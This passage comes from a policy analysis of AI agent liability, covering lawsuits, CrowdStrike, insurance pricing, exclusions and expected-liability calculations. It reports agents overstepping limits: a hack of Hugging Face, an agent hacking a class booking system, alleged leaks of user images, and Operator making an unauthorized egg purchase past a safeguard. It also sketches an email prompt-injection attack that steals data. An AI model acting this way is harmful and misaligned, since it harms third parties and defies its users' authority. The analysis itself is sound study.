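Some victims with a good claim never bring it. Hugging Face indicated it would take no legal action, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) describes CEO Delangue's request for computing and records as his alternative to a lawsuit.

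Hugging Face may have had commercial reasons as well. It hosts the work of AI developers, OpenAI was one of its customers, and in September it agreed to a takeover by Nvidia, which sells OpenAI many of its chips. A long lawsuit against OpenAI could have damaged these relationships. Many companies that agents harm will also be customers or suppliers of the developer, or hope to be.

Other victims lose too little to justify suing. Axios mentions an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. No lawyer would take a case worth only the price of a class. If agents did this a million times, the total harm could be substantial, but the developer might still pay nothing unless the victims could sue as a group or a regulator imposed a penalty for each violation.

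### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The software failure of 19 July 2024 shows how these obstacles combine when the loss is very large. The security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No AI agent was involved, but like many agents, CrowdStrike's software had deep access to its customers' machines. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports an estimated cost of $5.4 billion to the affected companies.

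Nobody had to search for the culprit, so detection and attribution were no obstacle. CrowdStrike's victims have struggled in court all the same. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* describes three lawsuits:

| Plaintiff | Claim | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers | Costs of delays and cancellations | Dismissed in June 2025; passengers appealing |
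| CrowdStrike shareholders | Misleading statements about software testing | Dismissed in January 2026; shareholders may amend |
| Delta Air Lines | About $500 million in losses | Pending in a Georgia state court |

The passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so no liability cap applied to them. They lost because the judge held that the federal law deregulating airlines overrides such claims. The shareholders had to show an intent to defraud, which poor testing alone does not establish, and the judge found that they had not plausibly alleged it.

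Of the three, Delta has the strongest position but also the clearest contract problem. CrowdStrike's lawyers told Delta in August 2024 that the contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. If the court enforces the cap, Delta can recover less than 2 percent of its claimed loss. Newsmax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reports that the Georgia judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, including a gross negligence claim that might defeat the cap.

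Even then, shared fault could reduce the award. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta turned down their offers of help. The US government also investigated Delta's own service breakdown after the outage and closed the investigation in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

If Delta won everything it asks for, CrowdStrike would pay about 9 percent of the estimated $5.4 billion in losses. If the cap holds and nobody else recovers, it would pay less than 0.2 percent. Private payments could make the true figure higher. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer is refusing a claim because, it says, third parties have fully compensated the airline. If CrowdStrike was one of them, it has paid more than the lawsuits show.

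CrowdStrike's market value fell by $25 billion in the 11 days after the outage, nearly five times the affected companies' estimated losses. Investors were presumably worried that CrowdStrike would lose customers as well as face lawsuits. Lost business could easily cost a developer more than damages if its agent caused a similar failure.

### The outages of November 2026

The outages of November 2026 suggest how much a larger failure could cost. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports estimates by the consultancy Anderson Economic Group that a failure of Microsoft's email and office services affected about 420 million people and cost roughly $7 billion, and that a nationwide halt to US flights on 13 November cost $1.9 billion.

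Agents did not cause these losses. Officials ruled out a coordinated cyberattack, and reporting on some of the outages points to rushed software updates. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, quotes a senator's office that linked the failures at several banks and the National Security Agency to botched fixes. AI systems had found so many security flaws that technical staff were repairing them faster than they could test the repairs. In that account, the AI worked much like a tool, since it reported the flaws and people made the changes. Giving up agents would therefore not have prevented those failures.

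An agent could still cause a failure of the same size. If its developer had to pay the full $7 billion, the bill would exceed the $4 billion a year that Anthropic earns from autonomy in the low case, but not the $18 billion a year it earns in the middle case. At the best-documented recovery rates from the CrowdStrike failure, the developer would pay between nothing and about $650 million.

### Death, injury and damaged property

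Several of these obstacles don't apply to physical harm. Someone knocked down by a delivery robot knows at once that they have been harmed, and can usually see whose robot it was. The injury is not a pure economic loss, so the victim can claim for medical bills and lost wages as well as pain. No contract caps the claim. The potential award is large enough to attract lawyers who work for a share of it, and an injured person seldom has a business relationship with the developer to protect.

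Claims for physical damage are also easier to fit into existing law. Courts have long experience with dangerous machines, and when an agent controls a machine, it matters less whether software is a product or data is property. If a warehouse agent drives a forklift through a wall, the owner can show the court physical damage to the building.

European law makes a similar distinction. Axios reports that a new EU product-liability directive takes effect in December 2026 and will make it easier to claim for harm from defective AI software. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under the directive, a family could have a claim if an agent erased its photographs, but PocketOS could not claim for its booking records.

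### Personal data and fixed damages

Privacy claims can also lead to payment more easily, because some statutes set a sum per person. People whose records leak often cannot prove they lost money, but California's privacy law lets them claim roughly $100 to $800 each if a business's poor security exposed certain kinds of personal data. At $100 each, a leak affecting 5 million people would cost $500 million, even if none of them proved a loss. Fixed sums also made Anthropic's copyright settlement expensive.

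These claims normally fall on the business that held the data. If a developer's agent broke into a hospital, the patients would sue the hospital, which would then have to recover the money from the developer, with the usual difficulties of proof. The developer is more exposed when the data belongs to its own users. According to National Law Review, Florida alleges that OpenAI's agents leaked images from ChatGPT users and posted them online. Such a leak would be easy to attribute, but images may not be among the kinds of data that carry fixed damages.

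### Two recovery shares compared

An invented example shows how much the kind of harm matters. Each percentage applies to the claims that have survived the steps above it.

| Step | Software agent causes financial losses | Delivery robot injures pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Victim notices the harm | 70% | 100% |
| Victim traces it to the developer's agent | 60% | 95% |
| Victim pursues a claim | 30% | 70% |
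| Victim proves fault and causation | 50% | 70% |
| Part of the loss that law and contract allow | 50% | 100% |
| Developer's share of the fault | 50% | 50% |
| Recovery share | 1.6% | 23% |

The software agent's victims face several moderate obstacles that together remove more than 98 percent of the cost to the developer. The pedestrians' advantage also comes from several moderate differences, mainly that more of them sue and that the law lets them recover their whole loss.

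In the earlier three-product example, the developer left its agent unguarded at any recovery share below one seventh, or about 14 percent. It would therefore skip the guards at a share of 1.6 percent and add them at 23 percent. It would not switch to the tool-like system at either share, because that required recovery of more than 2.5 times the harm.

At a recovery share of 1.6 percent, Anthropic's agents would have to cause more than $1.1 trillion of extra harm a year before liability outweighed the $18 billion that Anthropic earns from autonomy in the middle case. At 23 percent, about $77 billion of extra harm would be enough. A company that sold both software agents and robots could face both shares, and might reasonably keep a person in control of the robots while letting the software agents run autonomously.

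## What insurers cover, charge and refuse

Lawsuits over agents may take years to show what developers owe, but an insurer has to estimate it before selling a policy. The premium would be useful evidence because it reflects that estimate, which already accounts for victims who never sue or cannot prove their case. The figures used so far for the share of losses that victims recover were invented, and a premium would replace some of that guesswork.

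### How to read a premium

A premium has three parts: the expected loss, a margin in case the insurer has underestimated that loss, and an amount for commissions, claims handling and profit. Suppose a developer buys a policy with a $50 million limit, and the insurer estimates a 1 percent chance each year of paying the full amount. The expected loss is $500,000. The insurer suspects the true chance could be 2 percent, so it adds another $500,000. Commissions, claims handling and profit add $250,000, bringing the premium to $1.25 million.

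An outsider who knows only the premium and the limit can divide the premium by the limit and get 2.5 percent. This is a rough upper estimate of the probability the insurer assigns to a loss that uses up the whole policy. It is higher than the insurer's own 1 percent because the premium also covers margin and costs. If a typical claim were $5 million, the same expected loss of $500,000 would mean a 10 percent chance of a claim. An insurer that underprices its policies to win customers could also believe the risk is higher than the ratio suggests. The ratio also doesn't reflect harm above the limit, since the insurer pays $50 million whether the developer owes $50 million or $50 billion.

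### What the market offers

AI policies on sale in late 2026 have small coverage limits. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, sells a policy against errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October *Wall Street Journal* report in the *Hindustan Times*. The policy pays when a model performs worse than a level agreed in advance, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

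Several AI insurance specialists have backing from Lloyd's of London, a marketplace in which groups of investors share insurance risks. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), offers up to $50 million per customer, which Anthropic takes in as revenue in less than six hours at its October run rate. Another, Armilla, offers up to $25 million. A third, Testudo, began selling cover in January 2026 to larger businesses that use generative AI, so its policies are for deployers more than developers.

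OpenAI reportedly has more cover than any of these policies provides. CSIS cites an October 2025 *Financial Times* report that the company had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, though the amount may have changed since. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay to settle claims over copying books. No comparable figure for cover has emerged for Anthropic. CSIS describes the company as paying the settlement from its own balance sheet, but Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports only that Anthropic is using some of its own funds and that the exact amount is unclear.

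Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that a company funds to insure itself. A captive can help with tax and managing claims, but unless it buys cover from outside insurers, the risk stays with the same owners. The premium is then a transfer within the company and does not show what an outsider would charge.

The reports that give these limits do not give premiums, and no rate for a frontier developer has been found. This is the largest gap in the evidence on expected liability, because a premium is the closest thing to a market price for the harm agents do.

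The coverage limits cap what a developer might be paying. No sensible buyer would pay more than $300 million for $300 million of cover, and even that premium would be less than 2 percent of the $18 billion a year that autonomy earns Anthropic in the middle case. At the 2.5 percent rate from the example, the premium would be $7.5 million. At a 10 percent rate, a premium of $18 billion a year would buy about $180 billion of cover, and nobody sells that much.

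### Cover that nobody priced

Most insurance for AI harm is silent cover, meaning that it comes from policies that don't mention AI. For example, if a warehouse's AI agent drives a forklift through a neighbour's wall, the insurer will probably have to pay under the warehouse's ordinary liability policy, which covers damage to other people's property and doesn't exclude damage caused by AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that insurers once paid for cyberattacks in the same way, until they excluded these losses and sold separate cyber policies.

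Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risks covered by insurance are in this silent category. AIUC gave a similar figure in a July 2026 report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. AIUC does sell such policies, but Aon arranges cover of every kind and so has less to gain from exaggerating.

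Silent cover weakens the effect of liability on deployers. If a warehouse pays the same premium whether a person or an agent drives the forklift, it pays nothing for the agent's extra risk and has less reason to ask for a safer agent. The insurer's other customers bear part of the cost of that risk.

So far, insurers seem to have paid many AI-related claims. Gallagher's *AI liability not so silent* describes a survey in which a fifth of respondents reported that insured clients had suffered AI-related losses or made claims. Of those respondents, just over half reported full cover, 44 percent partial cover and 3 percent none. The survey doesn't show how large the losses were, and a Gallagher specialist warns that it can be hard to tell whether AI caused a loss or only contributed to it.

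Insurers may resist claims over an agent that exceeded its instructions. Many cyber policies refer to the actions of a "user", and CSIS reports that security chiefs have been advised to check what that word means. If it means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover an agent. Liability policies also commonly exclude harm that the customer "expected or intended". National Law Review predicts disputes over how this applies to autonomous systems, but argues that the usual rules of interpretation favour the customer.

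RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' regulatory filings. It says that businesses are adopting AI quickly while insurance for it remains fragmented. Misinformation was the most common type of incident, and most lawsuits concerned intellectual property, so an insurer pricing cover for an agent that can erase a database has to rely mainly on records of other kinds of harm. RAND also identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across several types of insurance at once.

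*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers were sorting AI risks by type. Some advertise cover for declining model performance, for example, and others for false statements or deepfakes. The comparison relies largely on public descriptions of the policies, so the authors regard their count of covered risks as an upper bound. Policy wording can be much narrower than the advertising. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that some AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude systems the customer cannot explain. A deployer whose agent switches to a newer model might lose cover without noticing.

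### Exclusions

Insurers are gaining the right to end silent cover. Verisk, whose standard policy forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and a group of other harms that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for those other harms, and the last applies to harm from a policyholder's products and completed work.

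Verisk's definition of generative AI, reproduced in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any trained system that can create text, images or code. Both an assistant that suggests a command and an agent that runs one meet this definition. Verisk's generative AI exclusions therefore make AI less attractive to deployers but give them no reason to prefer a tool-like system over an autonomous agent.

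The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further, with an exclusion for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. If wording this broad covers predictive text and old clinical software, a customer can argue that it is ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguous terms against the insurer.

Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. According to CSIS, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests for AI exclusions by April. These figures show how many insurers want the option to exclude AI, but far fewer may be using it. AIG, for example, automatically adopts Verisk's standard forms but has no current plans to apply the AI exclusion. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that it might not become clear how widely the exclusions were used until customers renewed their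 policies. In November, Bloomberg Law still described the rollout as limited.

CSIS may exaggerate how much cover insurers have already withdrawn. It reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business insurance and marks about 80 percent of the combinations as excluded. But a business needs only one policy to cover a given loss. If each risk were fully covered by exactly one type of insurance, 98 of the 112 combinations, or 88 percent, would still be excluded. The table also shows that cover for injury and physical damage remains available, which matters because these claims are the most likely to succeed.

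CSIS reports that Verisk confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting further exclusions for agents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in six days later, so that incident cannot have been the reason. In October a Verisk spokeswoman said only that the company was considering the exclusions.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected to AI exclusions that month. Nick Studer, who heads its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that they would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them. Marsh represents insurance buyers, so its objection is unsurprising, but Studer also conceded that agents create "genuinely novel exposures" that insurers, brokers and clients would have to manage together.

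### Why insurers hold back

Insurers might refuse to sell large policies because they expect AI to cause enormous harm. If so, their refusal would be evidence that liability could change what developers build. But they might refuse even if the expected loss were modest, because they don't know how large the harm will be and fear that many customers will suffer it at once.

An example shows how much the second concern can matter. An insurer has 1,000 business customers, each with a $10 million policy and a 1 percent yearly chance of a total loss. In the first case, the customers use different systems that fail independently. In the second, they all use the same model, and a single flaw would cause all of them a total loss at once.

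| | Separate failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money needed for a very bad year | $200 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly cost of keeping that money available, at 5 percent | $10 million | $500 million |

With separate failures, claims exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. With a shared failure, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The expected loss is $100 million a year in both cases, but with a shared failure, keeping enough money available to pay claims costs five times that amount. An insurer that also doesn't know whether the chance of failure is 0.1 percent or 10 percent may sensibly decline to offer a price.

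Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb one very large loss but could not afford a developer's mistake that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Silent cover, in which policies neither mention nor exclude AI, makes the problem worse, because an insurer whose existing customers already use Claude would be adding to the same risk if it also insured Anthropic.

Buyers' behaviour also points towards the second explanation. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that this much cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". If insurers were confident that the expected loss was enormous, they could quote an enormous premium and let the developers refuse it. Lewin-Smith has a product to sell, but his account fits the fact that no quote has been reported.

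The two explanations can both be partly true. Tufts Now reports that insurers lack reliable data and also fear exceedingly high costs. Insurers that specialise in AI say the largest developers' liabilities could reach tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, although that is not the expected cost. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning in its listing documents that any single insurer, and potentially the whole industry, might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic incident. A lack of capacity suggests that the possible loss is too large, and a lack of expertise suggests that it is unknown. But companies have good legal reasons to list every risk before selling shares, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.

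On balance, uncertainty and correlation between losses explain the shortage of coverage better than a high expected loss does. The losses could still turn out to be very large, because their size is unknown. The developer therefore can't use the shortage to estimate the expected loss in its decision rule.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC report published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry shares incident data and develops common standards. Because this would probably not be enough for catastrophes, it suggests a mutual insurer owned by the developers, or government support of the kind that nuclear power received. The report also finds that agents' capabilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability. This would make incidents more severe, so even a large record of past claims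 would understate future ones.

### What insurance changes for developers

Without insurance, a developer bears its liability directly, so the shortage of cover does not in itself weaken deterrence. A company with Anthropic's cash could pay a $1 billion judgment and stay in business, but a start-up that packages agents for hospitals could not. Many business customers also refuse suppliers that cannot prove they have insurance. The shortage could therefore shut out small vendors while the largest developers keep operating.

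Those developers may feel the effect mainly through their customers. If exclusions led deployers to buy a tenth less from Anthropic's agent business, the lost profit would be about $3 billion a year in the middle case, or 400 times the $7.5 million premium in the earlier example. CSIS thinks the effect could be larger, because many businesses effectively can't do what they can't insure. Sales figures don't support this yet. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October, when the exclusions had been available for most of a year. But few customers had lost their cover by then, so the effect on sales will become clear only if insurers start to use the exclusions widely.

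Insurers can also change how a customer uses an agent. The confirmation step described earlier cost a vendor $1,000 a year and prevented $4,000 of expected harm. If an insurer covers the harm unconditionally, the vendor saves $1,000 by leaving the step out, and the insurer loses an expected $4,000. Economists call this moral hazard. The insurer can prevent it by requiring the step or by charging $4,000 less to customers that have it. It might also insist on separate backups, narrow credentials and logs of everything the agent does, all of which would have helped PocketOS.

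Many AI insurers base their policies on simulated tests of how often a system makes errors, which amounts to an outside audit. CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters ask about a customer's controls over AI as a condition of cover, and that Munich Re evaluated an AI system for screening mortgages before insuring it. Insurers have improved safety in other industries. American fire insurers founded the body that still writes many of the country's fire codes, and car insurers paid for the crash-test institute whose ratings have influenced car design for decades.

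Insurers might, for example, demand better controls on agents that can read private data, receive content from untrusted sources and communicate with the outside world. Leung and colleagues conclude that insurers can't sensibly cover these agents without such controls. An attacker can hide instructions in an email to the agent and have it send the private data out. Removing any one of the three abilities would block this attack, and the agent could still do much of its work unsupervised.

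The record in cyber insurance is less encouraging. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, summarised by CSIS, concluded that cyber insurers largely failed to improve their customers' security. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required few security measures and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance further attacks. CSIS responds that cyber insurers never had the means to check what their customers were doing, and recommends licensed independent auditors for AI. That might help, but an insurer competing for customers may still hesitate to impose an unwelcome audit.

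Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tries to explain why insurance reduces harm more in some industries than in others. Insurance reduces harm if the insurer's monitoring, pricing and safety research outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. Trout, who works at AIUC, thinks insurance could help most with catastrophes that harm third parties, because customers have little reason to punish a company for these. He doesn't expect the market to achieve this on its own, so he proposes requiring the major developers to buy catastrophe cover, preferably from a single specialised mutual, and forbidding them to meet the requirement with a pure captive.

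Current policies are far from that design. Like a judgment-proof developer, an insurer with a $50 million limit gains from making disasters less frequent but rarely from making them less severe. It also has little leverage over a developer with more than $200 billion, which can go without the policy if it dislikes the terms. The insurer's conditions are more likely to influence small vendors and deployers.

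Conditions on cover can also discourage people from reporting safety problems. David Sacks, an investor on the White House's AI task force, has suggested that an insurer might cite a safety problem reported inside a company as grounds to deny its executives liability cover. He thinks this could make developers take the voluntary White House accord on internal controls more seriously. But an executive who could lose personal cover because of a report has a strong reason to prevent it, which is the same incentive to stay ignorant that Ramakrishnan describes.

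Insurance could favour tool-like systems most directly in work that professionals already insure. National Law Review describes an AI scribe that adds a false note to a patient's record. If a physician reads the note and misses the error, the patient has an ordinary malpractice claim, and the physician's policy should cover it. If the system turns the note into a prescription without anyone reading it, the insurer may argue that no professional made the mistake. An exclusion limited to agents would write this difference into the policy. A hospital could then keep its cover by having a physician approve each prescription, even if the developer kept selling agents to other customers.

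## Estimates for ordinary, severe and catastrophic harm

No frontier developer's liability insurance premium is public, so expected liability has to be inferred from published loss estimates or calculated from assumed inputs. The estimates mostly describe how large a loss could be. They seldom give its probability or the share a developer would pay, so a calculation has to assume both.

### Published loss estimates

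Insurers quoted in Hindustan Times put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, but they gave no method. It is unclear which losses they counted or over what period. They may have included copyright and chatbot claims, which a developer would face even if it sold no agents. Potential liability can also be far larger than expected liability. If ten plaintiffs each demand $10 billion and each has a 5 percent chance of winning, the potential liability is $100 billion and the expected liability is $5 billion. The insurers also sell AI cover, so they benefit from a large estimate.

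Insurers have studied large infrastructure failures in more detail. *Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a cyberattack that cuts power across the north-eastern United States. It estimates an economic loss of $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, with insurers paying less than a tenth. In 2023 Lloyd's estimated that an attack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. An agent with access to the same systems could conceivably do similar damage. But much of the loss in these scenarios is lost sales and output, which tort law often doesn't compensate.

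Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares potential AI harms with past disasters. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. He argues that an AI system could help someone cause an even worse version of either. The two figures don't measure how likely that is.

No known AI incident has come close to catastrophic harm. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the incidents leading labs have recently disclosed involved no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. Officials at OpenAI and Anthropic may expect much worse. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) cites an Axios report that they anticipate a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet,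 power or water, but notes that Axios named no specific sources.

### A calculation for one developer

The following calculations are for a developer with Anthropic's October revenue run rate. Every input is an assumption, including that revenue stays at that level for a year.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $81 billion |
| Share that agents bring in | 60% |
| Part of agent revenue lost by selling tool-like systems instead | 50% |
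| Margin on the lost revenue | 40% |
| Resulting value of autonomy per year | $9.7 billion |

These inputs are more cautious than those in the earlier middle case, which gave $18 billion, so liability can more easily exceed the value of autonomy. The liability estimate covers three kinds of extra harm that agents might cause.

| Harm | Assumed size and frequency | Assumed recovery share | Expected yearly cost if the developer pays all it owes | Expected yearly cost if it can pay $250 billion |
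|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Many small claims | Included in the cost | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Severe | $20 billion once a decade | 20% | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Catastrophic | $1 trillion, with a 1% chance each year | 100% | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Total | | | $10.9 billion | $3.4 billion |

If the developer could pay everything it owed, agents would cost it $1.2 billion a year more than they earned, and tools would be more profitable. If it could pay at most $250 billion, it would make a net $6.3 billion a year by selling agents. Tools would then become more profitable only if the yearly probability of the catastrophe rose above about 3.5 percent, compared with 0.9 percent if the developer could pay in full.

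The $0.5 billion for ordinary claims is 0.6 percent of revenue, similar to what Meta will pay the states each year. Many ordinary harms are tiny. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite a safeguard against such purchases. To reach $0.5 billion, the developer would have to refund about 16 million purchases of that size. Business customers lose more, but they may have signed away their claims. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated terms make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

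A severe loss of $20 billion is nearly four times the estimated cost of the CrowdStrike outage. The 20 percent recovery share is high, since CrowdStrike would pay about 9 percent of that cost even if Delta won its whole claim.

The 1 percent chance of a catastrophe has the weakest basis. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the probability of an extinction-level event at 5 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put it between 10 and 25 percent. These answers don't give a yearly rate for a trillion-dollar loss, and no court would exist to award damages after an extinction. Also, only the extra risk from selling agents is relevant. A developer that sold only tools could still test autonomous models internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a person could still misuse a tool-like system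 to plan an attack.

### Why the limit is about $250 billion

The limit is the roughly $237 billion in cash that Anthropic had after its listing, rounded up to $250 billion to allow for some borrowing. Insurance adds almost nothing at this scale. In a bankruptcy, the developer would lose the same amount however its suppliers and the victims divided it.

The developer probably couldn't raise $1 trillion by selling shares after its agent caused one of the costliest disasters in history, even if its market value was $1.63 trillion beforehand. New investors would put money in only if the company was worth more than it owed. It would have $250 billion in cash and owe $1 trillion in damages, so the rest of the business would have to be worth more than $750 billion, over half of what investors thought it was worth before the disaster. It would probably be worth less than that, because customers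 would leave and the government would probably suspend the company's models, while the payments for computing would continue.

The owners would therefore lose nearly everything, and their expected loss of about $16 billion a year is well above the $9.7 billion that autonomy earns. But the disaster itself would cause most of that loss, even if the law excused the company from paying any damages. The prospect of such a loss may well make managers cautious, and it should count in their decision, but liability law adds little to it.

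The exception is when the business could otherwise recover. For example, if the developer fixed the flaw within a week and customers had no better alternative, the damages would destroy a company that would have survived, and the true cost of liability would be closer to the $10.9 billion total.

The limit also changes expected liability only if courts award a large part of the loss. If they awarded 20 percent, the share assumed for the severe case, the developer would owe $200 billion for the catastrophe and could pay it. Its expected liability would then be $2.9 billion a year with or without the limit.

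### Guards in the same sums

The developer can also sell an agent with safeguards. Suppose the safeguards reduce agent revenue by a tenth, which lowers profit by $1.9 billion a year, and halve the probability of every kind of harm.

| Billions of dollars a year, relative to the tool-like system | Guarded agent | Unguarded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit before liability | 7.8 | 9.7 |
| Left after liability, if the developer pays all it owes | 2.3 | −1.2 |
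| Left after liability, if it can pay $250 billion | 6.1 | 6.3 |

In this example, a developer that could pay for all the harm from a catastrophe would still sell agents, but with safeguards. If the same developer had limited funds, it would slightly prefer to sell them without safeguards. Safeguards would then have to prevent about 57 percent of its expected liability to pay for themselves, compared with 18 percent if it could pay in full. Limited funds discourage safeguards more than they affect the choice between agents and tools.

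### Changing the inputs

Each row below changes only one input. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year, and the last column gives the yearly catastrophe probability at which tools become more profitable than unguarded agents.

| Change | Value of autonomy | Liability if paid in full | Liability with limited funds | Break-even probability with limited funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 3.5% |
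| Earlier low case for autonomy | 4.4 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 1.4% |
| Earlier middle case for autonomy | 17.6 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 6.7% |
| Ordinary claims of $5 billion a year | 9.7 | 15.4 | 7.9 | 1.7% |
| A $20 billion loss every year | 9.7 | 14.5 | 7.0 | 2.1% |
| $500 billion available to pay | 9.7 | 10.9 | 5.9 | 1.8% |
| A $16 trillion catastrophe | 9.7 | 160.9 | 3.4 | 3.5% |

While funds are limited, none of these changes alone makes liability exceed the value of autonomy, but two together can. If ordinary claims reached $5 billion a year and a $20 billion loss also happened every year, liability would be $11.5 billion. The developer would then be paying more than autonomy is worth for frequent harm that courts could measure, even without a catastrophe. Agents have caused far less harm than that so far.

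As in the earlier examples, the amount this developer expects to pay rises with the probability of a catastrophe but not with its size. However, a 3.5 percent yearly chance is very high for one company, because it amounts to a 30 percent chance over ten years. If five developers each ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one trillion-dollar catastrophe within the decade would be about 83 percent. A government that believed those odds would be unlikely to rely on lawsuits alone.

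### What different rules would do

The next table applies several proposed rules to the developer with $250 billion. The sizes of the changes are again assumptions.

| Rule | Assumed effect | Yearly liability cost |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | Base case | $3.4 billion |
| Strict liability | Ordinary claims double; recovery share for severe losses rises to 60% | $4.7 billion |
| Punitive damages of nine times compensation in every case | Ordinary and severe payments rise tenfold | $11.5 billion |
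| Statutory cap of $5 billion per event | Catastrophe payment falls to $5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Compulsory cover for another $100 billion | Premium of $6 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Shared residual liability among five equal developers | Each helps pay for the others' catastrophes | $10.9 billion |

Strict liability raises expected liability costs only modestly, because it mainly increases payouts for losses the developer can afford. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill the campaign group wrote for state legislatures, would impose strict liability for at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, $1 billion in property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would also override liability caps in contracts, stop developers from passing the cost to customers, and rule out the defence that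 a model acted autonomously. These provisions could raise the share of severe losses recovered from developers. But the bill doesn't require insurance, so most losses from a catastrophe would still go unpaid if the developer were ruined.

The same bill covers frontier models that only make recommendations, so a developer that switched from agents to tools would still be covered. It exempts models built for a single, well-defined task in a constrained setting, which gives developers a reason to sell narrower systems. The group's other proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would settle the question of whether frontier models are products by classifying them as products.

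Kahn warns that strict liability could hold back open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that is liable for whatever a customer does with its agent might prefer to offer the same service itself, because it would have more control and keep all the profit. Autonomy would then be worth more to the developer, offsetting part of the higher liability.

Punitive damages are one of the few rules that could change the developer's choice without changing its funds. But the total reaches $11.5 billion only if courts award them in every ordinary and severe case, even when the developer was careful, and at nearly the largest multiple the Supreme Court normally accepts. Weil proposes charging for uninsurable risk by increasing awards in smaller cases. The developer escapes $7.5 billion a year in expected liability for catastrophes because it cannot pay,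 and adding that amount to the smaller awards would bring its liability back to $10.9 billion.

A statutory cap lowers a developer's expected liability costs. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note that American law caps liability for nuclear accidents at the insurance available to the industry, but that the cap does not limit the harm. They still see some use in the model, because a developer might adopt demanding safety standards in return for a cap.

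Haykel describes a similar exchange, in which a developer gets immunity if it accepts outside audits and discloses how it manages risk. Under these estimates, if only a guarded agent qualified for full immunity, the developer would keep $7.8 billion with guards and $6.3 billion without them. It would therefore choose the guards, whereas under ordinary liability it was slightly better off without them. However, victims would receive nothing, and the audit would have to test the right things.

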